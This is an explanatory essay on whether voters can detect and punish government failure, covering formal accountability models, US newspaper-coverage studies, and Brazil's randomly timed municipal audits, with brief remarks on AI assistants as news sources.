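# AI assistants as news sources and voters' ability to detect and punish government failure

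## What voters need to know to punish a failing government

Electoral accountability means that voters use elections to remove officials who perform badly and keep those who perform well. This depends on information, because voters cannot punish the official who caused a failure if they never hear of it or blame the wrong office. Officials who know this have less reason to take care. Economists and political scientists have studied the problem for more than fifty years, mostly with older news sources in mind. People now also ask AI assistants about current events, and it is an open question whether these chatbots help voters notice bad government and vote against it.

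Many things have to go right for voters to punish a failing government, as an invented example shows. In the third year of a mayor's term, a road bridge in a mid-sized town collapses into the river. Nobody dies, but the crossing will be closed for two years. The mayor, who is the incumbent (the official or party now holding the office at stake), is running for re-election.

### From the bridge to the ballot

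Someone has to notice a failure before voters can punish the government for it. A fallen bridge is easy to notice, but the neglect behind it, such as a skipped inspection or a repair budget spent on something else, is harder to see. If the bridge had stood for another ten years, nobody outside the works department would have known about the neglect.

When a bridge collapses, voters also need someone to report what the government knew beforehand. Residents will hear about the collapse from their neighbours or when they reach the detour, but they will find out that an engineer warned city hall about corroded supports two years earlier only if a journalist, an auditor or an opposition councillor obtains the letter and publishes it.

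Voters must then judge which official or level of government caused an outcome or was responsible for it, a step called attribution. The town may own the bridge while the region pays for inspections and a national agency sets the weight limits. The mayor and the region will blame each other. A voter who picks wrongly punishes a blameless official and leaves the negligent one in office.

In the fourth step, the voter reconsiders their opinion of the mayor. Their prior belief is what they thought of her before they heard the news, and how far the collapse should shift it depends on how much it reveals about her. Finally, the voter has to sanction her, which means voting against an incumbent because of bad performance. They may not do so if they like the challenger even less, care more about schools, or stay at home.

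Losses at each step compound. If four in five voters got through each of the five steps, and getting through one made the next no easier, only about a third would get through them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Researchers can seldom observe the steps separately, but they can often measure the performance slope, which is how much support for an incumbent changes when measured performance changes by one unit. If mayors lose an average of two points of the vote for each extra bridge closure, the slope is two points per closure. A slope near zero may mean that voters failed to get through one of the steps, or that they understood what happened and decided that the closures were nobody's fault.

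A performance failure is an outcome clearly worse than a competent, honest official would have delivered with the same powers and circumstances. Voters who blame their mayor for a collapsed bridge could be right that it was one. But if a flood larger than any on record destroyed the bridge, any mayor would have lost it, and the wreckage would look much the same.

### Deterring bad conduct and choosing better officials

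In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) defines one person as accountable to another if she has a duty to act on the other's behalf and the other has the power to punish or reward her for how she does it. Voters use that power when they vote against a mayor, but theorists disagree about what they can achieve with it.

In the older account, elections work as a threat. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, assumed that all politicians have the same abilities and preferences, so replacing one with another gains voters nothing in itself. Each term, the incumbent learns how favourable conditions are, then decides how much effort to make. Voters see only performance, which in his model is effort multiplied by conditions, so they cannot tell hard work in bad conditions from little effort in good ones. The best they can do is set a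 standard for performance and re-elect any incumbent who meets it.

The standard is hard to get right, because the incumbent makes little effort if it is too low, and if it is too high she decides that re-election is not worth the trouble, stops trying and takes what she can from the office while she has it. In Ferejohn's simplest case, where all conditions between the worst and the best are equally likely and each unit of effort is equally burdensome, the best standard gets effort out of the incumbent in half of all terms. In the other half, she gives up because conditions are too poor, and the voters remove her. The more she values the office, the more they can ask of her, up to a limit. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, later found a flaw in Ferejohn's solution, which has voters hold to one fixed standard. Voters do better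 with standards that grow more lenient over an official's time in office, because an easier future makes the job more worth keeping and so lets voters demand more at the start.

So far, this section has treated the electorate as one person. In Ferejohn's model, voters lose control of the incumbent when each judges her by what he personally receives. She needs only a majority, so she can satisfy the voters who demand the least, and those left out do better by asking for less. Voters undercut one another until they all demand nothing and receive nothing. They can avoid this only if they agree to judge her by a single measure of how the whole town is doing. That agreement is easier to maintain when her performance is common knowledge, meaning that people know about it and know that others do too. A front page that the whole town reads can create common knowledge, while a private conversation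 usually cannot.

The problem with threatening to vote out a mayor if a bridge collapses is that the vote comes after the collapse and cannot undo it. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) set out this objection in *Accountability and Information in Elections* and credit it to Fearon. If voters see any difference between how the incumbent and the challenger are likely to perform in future, a sensible voter picks the better prospect, even if another voting rule would have made the incumbent behave better. On this view, voters use elections to select officials. Past performance matters as evidence of what sort of official the mayor is, and she maintains bridges because a collapse would make her look like the wrong sort.

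The two accounts disagree about the flood. A voter who is selecting a good mayor, and who knows that no mayor could have coped with the flood, has learned nothing about this one and so has no reason to vote her out. Ferejohn's voter cannot tell whether the flood or neglect was to blame, and must enforce the standard anyway, or politicians will have no reason to meet it. Fearon's objection seems the stronger of the two, since voters rarely believe that candidates are interchangeable, but it does not settle how well voters will do. Ashworth and colleagues show that a society can get stuck in an "accountability trap". Voters who expect little treat a mediocre term as normal, so politicians make little effort and the expectation comes true. This can happen even when a neighbouring society with the same laws is better governed.

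### How far one failure should move a voter

If voters select, the fourth step has a right answer, and Bayes' rule supplies it. The rule is a theorem of probability that tells a person how to revise a belief in the light of evidence:

chance that the incumbent is good, given a failure = (chance of a failure under a good incumbent × prior chance that she is good) ÷ overall chance of a failure

Suppose that half of all incumbents are good, so a voter's prior belief that the incumbent is good is 0.50. Failures occur in 20% of terms under a good incumbent and in 60% under a bad one. Out of 100 incumbents, the 50 good ones will preside over 10 failures and the 50 bad ones over 30. Only 10 of the 40 incumbents who preside over a failure are good, so a voter who sees a failure should lower that belief from 0.50 to 0.25.

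Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the outcome was outside the mayor's control, in which case the chance of failure is 40% whoever governs. The failure rate is then 30% under a good mayor (the average of 20% and 40%) and 50% under a bad one (the average of 60% and 40%). Bridges still collapse 40 times in 100, but 15 of those collapses now happen under good mayors, so after a collapse a voter's belief that the mayor is good drops only to 15/40, or 0.375.

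Whether that costs the mayor a vote depends on the challenger. In the model of Ashworth and colleagues, the voter keeps an incumbent who is at least as likely as the challenger to be good. This example assumes the challenger has a 0.35 chance of being good, a little below the average incumbent's, since incumbents have already won at least once.

| | The outcome reflects the incumbent | Even chance that it lay outside her control |
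|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under a good incumbent | 20% | 30% |
| Failure rate under a bad incumbent | 60% | 50% |
| Belief that she is good, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief that she is good, after | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Vote, with a cutoff of 0.35 | Remove | Keep |

The voters in the two columns accept the same facts about the bridge and want the same things from a mayor. They vote differently because they disagree about whether the mayor is to blame. With these numbers, a voter switches to supporting her once he thinks there is a 40% chance of an outside cause, so a mayor in trouble can keep his vote by raising enough doubt, without proving her innocence.

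Prior beliefs can also keep a voter from punishing the mayor. An admirer who started at 0.80 and blames her entirely for the collapse should still fall only to 0.57, and will vote for her again. In the first column, anyone who started above roughly 0.62 votes to keep her. So a voter who does not punish a scandal may still have noticed it and reasoned well. Real voters don't follow this rule exactly, and some punish officials for bad luck, but the rule gives a benchmark for judging them.

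### When better-informed voters get worse government

If officials don't change their behavior, voters can only gain from knowing more, as the example suggests. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) proves this, and also shows that knowing more can hurt voters once politicians adjust to what voters can see.

In their main model, moderate politicians want what the voter wants and extremists want something else. For example, the voter might want money spent on bridges while the extremist wants a stadium. A voter who can see how well life in the town is going, but not the budget, is more likely to notice a large diversion of funds than a small one. Each bit of money the extremist moves back to bridges slightly improves her chances of going unnoticed, so she compromises. If the voter can read the budget, compromise no longer helps the extremist because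 any spending on the stadium reveals what she is. She must then either spend exactly as a moderate would or stop pretending to be one.

Whether the extremist pretends to be a moderate or builds her stadium depends on how much the next term matters to her. If half of all politicians are moderates, she pretends when the next term carries more than about 29% of the total weight. If she pretends, the better-informed voter gets a well-kept bridge in the first term, but he cannot tell her from a moderate, so he re-elects her and gets the stadium afterwards. If she builds the stadium right away, he gets a worse first term than the ignorant voter does, but he can at least tell that she is an extremist. In either case, the loss can outweigh the gain, depending on the numbers.

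In a second model by Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, politicians differ in talent and choose how hard to work. The voter is strictly better off not seeing their effort if it does at least as much good when the politician is talented as when she is not. A voter who can see how hard the mayor worked takes that into account when judging her talent, so extra work earns her little credit. If he sees only results, working harder makes her look more talented.

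Stronger incentives can also make it harder for voters to tell good politicians from bad ones, even when voters see the same information as before. Ashworth and colleagues give a numerical case in which 60% of politicians are good. At moderate effort, a good official delivers 37 units of public services and a bad one 35. When holding office becomes twice as valuable, both work harder and deliver 39 and 38. Services improve in the first term, but the gap between good and bad officials halves, so random events hide it more easily. The chance of having a good official in the second term falls from about 76% to 69%. Across both terms, the voter ends up slightly worse off, at 63.5 against 63.7. This loss arises only where effort makes up for a lack of talent. Stronger incentives help in both terms where effort and talent reinforce each other.

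Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, makes the distinction that matters most for news, between information about what an official did and information about how it turned out. His abstract example can be illustrated with a mayor who must decide whether to close an ageing bridge that is equally likely to be dangerous or sound. Half of all mayors are able, but no mayor knows whether she is. An able mayor always recognises a dangerous bridge but can only guess when the bridge is sound. A less able mayor always guesses. If the public sees the mayor's decision and later learns the bridge's true condition, leaving a dangerous bridge open proves that she is not able, while closing a sound one doesn't hurt her reputation. She therefore has an incentive to close the bridge whatever her own judgment. When all mayors do that, they are right half the time, and the public learns nothing about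 any of them. If the public could learn only whether the mayor's decision was right, she would follow her judgment and be right five times in eight.

These arguments do not justify hiding government failures from voters. In Prat's model, the public benefits from seeing the consequences of officials' decisions, including a collapse. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita assume that even poorly informed voters feel the results of policy in their own lives, and they say they are not claiming that voters would be better off knowing less than they do now. Ferejohn's model favors informing voters, because officials can take more for themselves the more they know that voters do not. The danger is that close coverage of how officials make decisions can lead them to act in ways that look competent.

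### When voters have only a report

In the worked example, the voter knew for certain whether a failure had occurred. Most voters have to rely on an information source, and two numbers describe how accurate it is. The catch rate is the share of real failures that the source reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a failure in which the source reports one.

Suppose 40 of 100 towns had a real failure during the mayor's term. A regional newspaper reports 30 of these failures, a catch rate of 75%. It also wrongly reports failures in 6 of the other 60 towns, a false-alarm rate of 10%. A reader who sees a story of failure can be fairly confident in it, because 30 of the 36 stories are true. The absence of a story is weaker evidence of good government than it seems, because 10 of the 64 towns without one had a failure. An editor can lower the false-alarm rate by holding back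 every doubtful story, but this also lowers the catch rate because some of those stories are true.

An AI assistant is a conversational system that runs on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. When a voter asks an assistant why the bridge fell, it often searches the web, draws on some of the pages it finds and writes an answer in its own words. The voter gets assistant-mediated news, an answer or summary in place of the original report. Like a newspaper, this news has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, and both depend in part on whether a reporter obtained the engineer's letter.

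## Newspaper coverage and accountability in the United States

Places with more political news tend to have better-informed voters and more diligent politicians, but the news may not be the cause. People who care about politics read more about it, and a busy politician gives reporters more to write about. To measure the effect of coverage itself, researchers need places where the amount of coverage differs for reasons unrelated to the voters or the politician. Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, found such places by comparing newspaper sales with the map of congressional districts. Their approach relies on the fact that a newspaper is more likely to investigate a local problem if most of its readers live in the area.

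### How well newspapers fit districts

Each member of the US House of Representatives represents one district, but newspapers sell mostly in and around their home city, and their sales areas often cross district lines. An editor has much less reason to cover any one representative closely when the paper's readers are spread across ten districts than when nearly all of them live in one.

Snyder and Strömberg call the fit between newspapers and districts "congruence". They start with the share of each newspaper's readers who live in the district. Since several newspapers may sell in the same county, they then average these shares, giving more weight to the papers that sell more copies there:

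congruence = sum over all newspapers of (the paper's share of newspaper sales in the county × the share of its readers who live in the district)

Suppose a local paper makes three quarters of the newspaper sales in a county and has 90% of its readers in the district, while a big-city paper makes the other quarter and has 10% of its readers there. Congruence is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the two papers' shares of sales were swapped, congruence would fall to 0.30.

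Voters with the same representative can read newspapers with very different audiences. In the north of one Missouri district, the main paper was the St. Joseph News-Press, which had 93% of its readers in the district. People in the south read the Kansas City Star, which had only 18% of its readers in the district.

Newspapers write more about a House member when more of their readers live in the member's district. Snyder and Strömberg counted articles about House members in 161 newspapers from 1991 to 2002. A typical paper ran about 100 articles a year on a representative. A paper whose readers all lived in the district ran about 50 more a year than one with no readers there. Much of this coverage concerned the representative's record. They cite Douglas Arnold's study of 25 newspapers, which found that the policy work the papers covered most was voting in Congress, taking positions and seeking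 benefits for the district.

### Testing whether the fit is accidental

The design assumes that congruence affects voters and politicians only through news coverage and is unrelated to anything else that matters to them, such as voters' interest in politics. This is plausible because newspaper sales depend on distance from the city and on who lives nearby, while state mapmakers must give districts equal populations and also try to please parties and protect incumbents. But congruence is low in big cities because they contain many districts, and city voters differ from rural ones in many other ways.

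Snyder and Strömberg therefore made two stricter comparisons. The first compared voters in different counties choosing between the same candidates in the same year, so nothing about the candidates could explain the difference. The second used redistricting, the redrawing of district lines after each census. They held each newspaper's sales in each county fixed at their long-run average, so congruence could change only when a line moved. The new lines of 1992 raised congruence in 1,376 counties and lowered it in 1,532. As a result, coverage of their representative rose or fell for people whose newspaper had not changed. The estimated effects on voters' knowledge were about the same in both comparisons.

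Voters in congruent counties were no better at naming a senator or at saying which party controlled each chamber of Congress. If they were simply more interested in politics, they should have known more about these things too. In the redistricting comparison, 2 of 40 other characteristics of the voters, places and races were related to congruence at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

The evidence on politicians is weaker because a representative has one record for the whole district, so researchers cannot compare counties within it. Redistricting also changes who the voters are, so a change in the representative's behavior afterward may be a response to the new voters.

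### From articles to federal spending

Snyder and Strömberg estimated an effect at each link in the chain from newspapers to government policy. Their headline figures are for the extreme contrast between a district with no fit and one with a perfect fit. The average district scored 0.45, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 0.24. In their conclusion, they mistakenly give the standard deviation as 0.45, which makes typical effects look nearly twice as large as they are. The last column of the table uses 0.24.

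| Outcome | From no fit to perfect fit | For a typical difference in fit |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about the representative, per newspaper and year | About 50 more | About 12 more |
| Voters who can name a House candidate | 28 percentage points more | 7 points more |
| Representative's appearances as a witness at hearings | 46% more | 11% more |
| Gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records | 25% narrower | 6% narrower |
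| Federal spending per person | 10% more | 2.4% more |

The effect on knowledge is the largest and best supported. Only 31% of people could name a House candidate, and moving from no fit to a perfect fit raised their chances of doing so about as much as going from a grade-school education to some college. Coverage made less difference on easier questions, since 92% could already pick out the incumbent's name from a list.

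Members of Congress testify before committees to argue for projects in their districts, on average about four times in each two-year Congress. Testifying takes preparation, so it is a reasonable sign of effort. The narrower gap in voting records suggests that representatives who are watched more closely follow their party less and their district more. The results on committee assignments are less clear. Members from congruent districts at first seemed more likely to sit on committees that steer money to particular places, such as agriculture and public works, but the pattern faded once Snyder and Strömberg controlled for other differences between districts. In most of their comparisons, these members were less likely to sit on the judiciary and foreign affairs committees, which deal with national policy.

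The spending result is large, but it calls for caution. The programmes paid out about $2,700 per person a year, so a 10% effect is worth about $270. In the redistricting comparison, the effect fell to between 3% and 5% and was hard to tell from zero. Snyder and Strömberg think this is because Congress commits much of the money years ahead. Higher federal spending in a district is also an awkward measure of good government, because taxpayers in other districts pay for most of it.

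### State legislators, whom few voters can name

If newspapers matter because they tell voters things they would not otherwise hear, their coverage might matter more for obscure offices, such as state legislator. In a 2018 survey, only 10% of people could name their state legislator. Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applied the same design to 98 state legislative chambers from 2000 to 2022.

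State districts are small, so few newspapers have most of their readers in a single district, and average congruence is only 0.14. It still differs sharply between some neighbouring districts. In one district in western Wisconsin, the leading paper was the Eau Claire Leader-Telegram, and 53% of its readers lived there. Voters in the next district mostly bought the St. Paul Pioneer Press, from across the border in Minnesota. Only 6% of that paper's readers lived in the district, so it had little reason to write about the district's state senator.

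A one-standard-deviation increase in congruence, here 0.19, raised the share of people who could name their legislator by 2.9 percentage points, more than a quarter of the starting level. It also reduced the share of presidential voters who left the legislative race blank from about 4% to 3.4%. As with Congress, congruence had no effect on people's general knowledge of politics.

Legislators in better-covered districts worked somewhat harder. For the same increase in congruence, they missed 3.0% of votes instead of 3.3% and sponsored about two more bills. The difference between the voting records of narrowly elected Democrats and Republicans shrank by about 5%. The effects are modest, but Myers found them across many states and during a period when many readers moved online.

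### Local television informs voters but seldom moves politicians

Using data that ended in 2004, Snyder and Strömberg found that the fit between television markets and districts made no difference to whether voters could name a candidate. *Television Market Size and Political Accountability in the US House of Representatives* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer 2022) uses more detailed data from a later period. Federal rules divide the country into 210 local television markets. The Salt Lake City market covers all four of Utah's districts, while Texas has 20 markets for 36 districts, so a typical Texas station has fewer representatives to cover.

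Balles and colleagues searched the captions of news programmes on 142 stations from 2009 to 2018. A station mentioned each representative about 17 times a year in markets with up to four districts and about 7 times in markets with five to nine, although the second estimate is imprecise. Voters in the markets with fewer districts were 2.5 to 3 percentage points more likely to know basic facts about their representative, such as name and party. Their knowledge of senators, who represent whole states, did not depend on the number of districts in the market.

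Balles and colleagues compared about 180,000 of representatives' votes on bills with what their constituents seemed to want. They inferred constituents' wishes from local campaign donors, assigning each donor the position that the donor's industry or ideological group had taken on the bill. Representatives voted with the majority of these donors about 72% of the time, and a better fit between television market and district made almost no difference overall. But among representatives who had won their last election by less than five points, an increase in fit of two standard deviations raised agreement by 2.7 percentage points.

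The evidence that fit matters in close districts is thin. An estimate this large would turn up nearly one time in ten even if fit had no effect there, and donors are a small and unusual group of constituents. The effect is plausible, because publicity should matter more to a politician who might lose. On Ferejohn's account of elections as a threat, a representative in a safe seat can ignore even well-informed voters. Still, the evidence that television makes voters better informed is stronger than the evidence about when representatives respond.

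### Do better-informed voters remove more incumbents?

On average, newspaper coverage increases incumbents' electoral advantage. Snyder and Strömberg found that coverage helped voters recall the incumbent's name much more than the challenger's. Incumbents had an advantage of 8 to 13 percentage points, which was about 1 point larger where newspapers covered them more. Myers measured the advantage in state legislatures by comparing how parties that had barely won or barely lost a seat did in the next election. Holding the seat gave a party an advantage of about 4 points, and a one-standard-deviation increase in congruence, the match between newspaper markets and legislative districts, added about 1 more.

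Covered incumbents may do better because they work harder and deserve to, which would be good for accountability. Another benign explanation, which Myers attributes to Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2008), is that voters who know more when they first choose an official are more confident in the choice, so later news is less likely to change their minds. But voters may simply prefer a familiar name, and Myers warns that coverage might then protect incumbents who perform badly.

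If newspapers help voters punish failure, the performance slope, meaning how strongly incumbents' electoral support depends on their performance, should be steeper in places with more coverage. The average effect of coverage across all incumbents cannot test this, because coverage might help good incumbents and hurt bad ones.

Some studies address a related question, whether voters punish extreme candidates more when they have more news. Myers found that the electoral reward for being the more moderate candidate was about 16% larger for each standard deviation increase in congruence. In *Local Newspapers and Ideological Accountability in US House Elections*, Canes-Wrone and Kistner (2023) found that coverage made only a modest difference for House incumbents, who already have a voting record, and a much larger one for challengers. They also found signs that the effect had weakened over time.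 These results show that voters use news to choose between candidates, but a candidate's ideology is little evidence of how well the government does work such as inspecting bridges.

A member of Congress can work to bring money to the district and still lose votes over national legislation. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who had served 42 years in the House, represented a district that closely matched the areas its newspapers served. In 1994 he appeared as a witness at congressional hearings 14 times, often to ask for money for local projects. The Houston Chronicle reported on that work and on his support for a crime bill that banned assault weapons. He lost his seat that year, partly because of the bill, according to accounts that Snyder and Strömberg cite.

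### Mayors, crime and wages

*Why We Can't Have Nice Things (in American Cities)*, a book manuscript on city elections by de Benedictis-Kessner (2025), tests more directly how much a mayor's vote share depends on the city's performance. Residents have trouble judging crime and wages for themselves, because few people are victims of a crime in any one year and a person's own pay is a poor guide to the city's economy. Across about 2,200 races in which a mayor sought re-election, neither the change in crime nor the change in wages over the previous year had a clear effect on the mayor's share of the vote.

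De Benedictis-Kessner then took the smaller set of cities with data on how often newspapers mentioned local government and split it into halves with heavier and lighter coverage. In the half with heavier coverage, mayors lost about 10 percentage points for each additional crime per 100 residents. A typical change in crime was 0.68 per 100 residents, which implies a loss of about 7 points, although the figure in the manuscript's text is 3.5. In the half with lighter coverage, the estimated effect was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. Judging by the standard errors in the manuscript, a difference this large between the two groups would rarely occur by chance.

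The results for wages go in the same direction but are much less certain. Mayors gained about 2 points from 1% faster wage growth where coverage was heavier and nothing where it was lighter, but the difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance. For city councillors, the wage estimates go in the opposite direction.

Of these studies, only this one shows coverage changing how voters respond to conditions a government is supposed to manage. Its sample is small, with 128 mayoral races in the heavier-coverage group for crime and 141 in the other. It also lacks the safeguard of Snyder and Strömberg's design. Cities whose newspapers write a lot about local government may differ from other cities in ways that also affect how people vote. And since mayors only partly control crime, voters who respond more strongly to it could be partly punishing mayors for bad luck.

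Coverage can also direct voters' anger at a particular official. San Francisco voters recalled their district attorney, Chesa Boudin, in June 2022, when violent crime was at its lowest in decades. That year, more than half of the San Francisco Chronicle's articles about crime mentioned Boudin, and fewer mentioned the mayor, London Breed, who had more authority over the police. De Benedictis-Kessner does not claim that the articles caused the recall, and a well-funded campaign was also blaming Boudin for crime.

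### As newspapers close

Local coverage is becoming scarcer. Nearly three American newspapers closed each week in the past year, according to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), an article from Northwestern University's Medill Local News Initiative. The number of counties with no local news source rose by 26 to 238, the largest one-year increase in records that go back at least five years. In southern Illinois, a 130-mile stretch across five counties has almost no local journalism. Poynter (2025) reported that the country had lost nearly 3,500 newspapers and more than 270,000 newspaper jobs over the previous two decades. New digital sites have opened, but Fortune (2025) reported that the vast majority are in cities and suburbs.

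Snyder and Strömberg doubted in 2008 that the internet would make up for such losses, because most people come across local political news while reading something else rather than by looking for it, and because reporting costs as much for a website as for a printed page. Both points apply to AI assistants, which answer the questions people think to ask and may also reduce the income that pays for reporting.

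Studies of newspaper fit compare places where newspapers write more or less about a particular politician. They do not directly measure the effect of a newspaper closing, which also takes away news about the school board, the courts and everyone else. A strike that shut Pittsburgh's two main newspapers for eight months in 1992 came closer to a closure, and its causes were unrelated to how much residents cared about politics. Mondak (1995) studied the strike's effects, but Snyder and Strömberg note that the survey asked only vaguely worded questions about people's knowledge of local politics.

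De Benedictis-Kessner studied the purchase of local television stations by Sinclair, a national broadcaster. Earlier research had found that such takeovers reduced local coverage. Mayors lost about 5 points for each additional crime per 100 residents in cities without a Sinclair station, and nothing in cities with one. But when de Benedictis-Kessner tested this difference directly, it could have been due to chance.

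## Brazil's randomly timed audits of mayors

Editors do not choose at random which mayors to cover, and mayors only partly control crime and wages. A better test of whether information helps voters punish failure would use misconduct for which the mayor is clearly responsible, and would randomize which voters hear about it before they vote. Brazil's federal government came close to this in 2003, when it began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. The auditors reported on some municipalities before the October 2004 mayoral elections and on others afterward. Ferraz and Finan (2008) compared the two groups in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*.

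### What the auditors looked for

The Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), the federal comptroller's office, drew the municipalities alongside the national lottery and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. The first draw selected 26 municipalities, one per state, and later draws selected 50 or 60. All municipalities with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants, about 92% of the total, were eligible.

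For each audit, the CGU collected records of federal transfers from 2001 to 2003 and sent 10 to 15 auditors for about ten days. They checked accounts and receipts, visited sites to see whether public works existed, and heard complaints from residents. The CGU sent its report to prosecutors, the federal court of accounts and the municipal council, posted a summary online and gave it to the main media. Most of the spending predated the programme, so mayors had little chance to change their behaviour because of it. Researchers could check what an AI assistant tells voters against the real failures recorded in these reports.

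Ferraz and Finan counted three kinds of violation in the reports: fraud in awarding contracts, diversion of public funds, and paying more than the market price. São Francisco do Conde, in the state of Bahia, hired a firm called Mazda, without inviting other bids, to build about nine kilometres of road. Similar roads cost about 1 million reais, but the municipality paid 5 million. Mazda, which had no experience in construction, paid another firm 1.8 million to do the work and gave the mayor's family an apartment worth 600,000 reais. Ferraz and Finan recorded the contract as a case of overpayment. They counted violations regardless of how much money went missing.

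### One election, with and without the reports

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so Ferraz and Finan studied the 373 audited municipalities with first-term mayors, who could run again. The CGU released its findings before the election in 205 of them and after it in the other 168. A lottery set the order of the audits, so Ferraz and Finan could use the second group to see how mayors with similar records did when voters had not seen an audit. The two groups differed on only 3 of 90 characteristics, and the auditors found similar levels of corruption in both. Mayors from the governor's or president's party did not get more favorable reports before the election.

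On average, mayors audited before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win re-election. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But as with newspaper coverage, the average can be small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out, as would happen if audit reports hurt the mayors they exposed as corrupt and helped the honest ones they cleared.

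The pattern by number of violations suggests that voters cared about corruption all along but didn't know which mayors were corrupt. Where the audit came after the election, about 40% of mayors won re-election almost regardless of how many violations the auditors later found, so the performance slope was close to zero. Where the audit came first, 53% of mayors with no violations won, compared with about 20% of those with three.

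In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, an audit report with no violations raised a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and each violation lowered it by 7. A report with one violation therefore made almost no difference, a report with two lowered the chance by 7 points, or 17% of its usual level, and a report with three lowered it by almost 14 points.

These well-known figures depend on Ferraz and Finan's decision to drop 11 municipalities with more than five violations. With all 373 municipalities included, the estimated effect is 3.8 points per violation and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, gives the 7-point figure in its summary, *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*, without mentioning the exclusion.

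Voters probably did punish corruption, but the size of the punishment is uncertain. The 11 municipalities were extreme cases, and a straight line fits the full data badly because mayors with four or more violations did slightly better than those with three. When Ferraz and Finan fitted a curve to all 373 municipalities, three violations reduced the probability of re-election by 17.7 points, an effect unlikely to be due to chance. Among mayors who ran again, each extra violation also reduced the margin of victory by 3.4 points, with no municipalities excluded.

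Researchers also disagree about what counts as a violation. *Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (Dahis, Mattsson and Sales, 2025) used the language model GPT-4 to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. It counted an average of 0.96 cases of corruption per report in the early audits, while Ferraz and Finan had counted 1.93 in the same audits for a later paper of their own. Estimates of the share of audited money involved in corruption also differed, and human coders disagreed with one another almost as much as with GPT-4. Dahis and colleagues did not redo the voting analysis. Random errors in the count would usually make voters' response look weaker than it was, but the disagreement makes it hard to say how much misconduct "two violations" represents.

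### What voters already believed

A report should change a voter's mind only if it differs from what the voter expected. Auditors found an average of 1.74 violations per municipality, and at least one violation in almost three quarters of municipalities. A voter who assumed that the mayor had committed about one violation would learn little from a report of one. That voter would think better of the mayor after a clean report and worse after a report of three, which matches the pattern in the election results.

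Ferraz and Finan inferred voters' prior beliefs from the point at which audit reports stopped helping mayors and began to hurt them, which was about one violation. On this reading, voters tolerated the amount of corruption they expected and punished only what exceeded it. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, but it means a mayor can escape punishment for real misconduct if voters assume that all politicians steal.

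The gain for honest mayors depends on the CGU publishing its findings even when it found nothing wrong. This let voters distinguish a mayor whom auditors had cleared from one whom nobody had investigated. Most news doesn't let voters do this, because newspapers seldom report that contracts were in order.

Ferraz and Finan think it unlikely that voters punished mayors for being too clumsy to hide their corruption, rather than for the corruption itself. If corrupt mayors were also less capable, they should have done worse at the polls even where the audit came after the election, and they did not.

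### Did radio spread the findings?

Few people in small Brazilian municipalities read newspapers, and only 8% of municipalities had local television. About 27% of the municipalities in the study had a local AM radio station, which was the main source of political news there. Many stations ran phone-in programmes on which listeners complained about public services.

Audits changed elections much more in these places. The table shows the estimated effect on a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points, calculated from Ferraz and Finan's results.

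| Violations in the report | All 373: no station | All 373: one station | Without the 11 extreme cases: no station | Without the 11 extreme cases: one station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | +17 | −3 | +24 |
| Two | −4 | −5 | −7 | −11 |
| Three | −4 | −16 | −9 | −29 |

Ferraz and Finan highlight the 11-point loss for two violations and the 17-point gain for a clean report, but these figures come from different samples. Radio made only a small difference in either sample for mayors with two violations. It mattered much more for those with a clean report or three violations. Overall, each violation hurt a mayor more where there was a radio station. That pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 17-point gain on its own is less certain.

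It is harder to show that radio caused the difference. The lottery determined when the CGU audited a municipality, but radio stations were not placed at random. Municipalities with a station might also have had better-educated voters or stronger opposition parties. Ferraz and Finan therefore allowed the effect of audits to vary with literacy, income, inequality, population density and the share of people living in towns, and then with political competition and the presence of a judge. The estimated role of radio grew. They also found that mayors lost 22 points for three violations where 90% of households owned a radio, and 8 points where 75% did. Newspapers and television sets made no clear difference.

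These checks make the radio explanation more plausible, but they cannot rule out unmeasured differences. The sample is also small. Only about 100 municipalities had a station, and dividing them by audit timing and number of violations leaves about ten in each group.

There is also no direct evidence of what voters heard. Ferraz and Finan had no voter survey or recordings of broadcasts, so they relied on press reports from the campaign. In Viçosa, a small city in Alagoas, the mayor's opponent publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large screen in the city centre, and won by 200 votes. Voters there could have learned about the audit without a radio. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) gives examples of stations discussing audits in later years, including a 2012 programme in Ceará about a neighbouring municipality. A broadcast can also let voters know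 that others have heard the same findings, whereas a later Brazilian trial gave audit findings to voters individually.

Evidence from Mexico supports the idea that local stations matter. In *Publicizing Malfeasance*, Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2020) compared places where access to local broadcasters and the timing of audits differed for reasons plausibly unrelated to politics. Each additional local station increased voters' punishment of serious misconduct, or their reward for a clean record, by up to 1 percentage point. An earlier version, *Revealing Malfeasance* (2014), found no effect from stations based in other municipalities. This fits what Snyder and Strömberg found about American newspapers and where their readers live.

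### Voters may have reacted to lost money

Voters could also have punished corrupt mayors without hearing about the audits. Brollo (2010), in *Who Is Punishing Corrupt Politicians*, found that the federal government cut infrastructure transfers by about 26% to municipalities with more than two reported violations. Infrastructure spending there also fell. Brazilians have a saying about politicians who steal but get things done, and voters who tolerate such mayors may turn against them if they lose federal money and deliver less.

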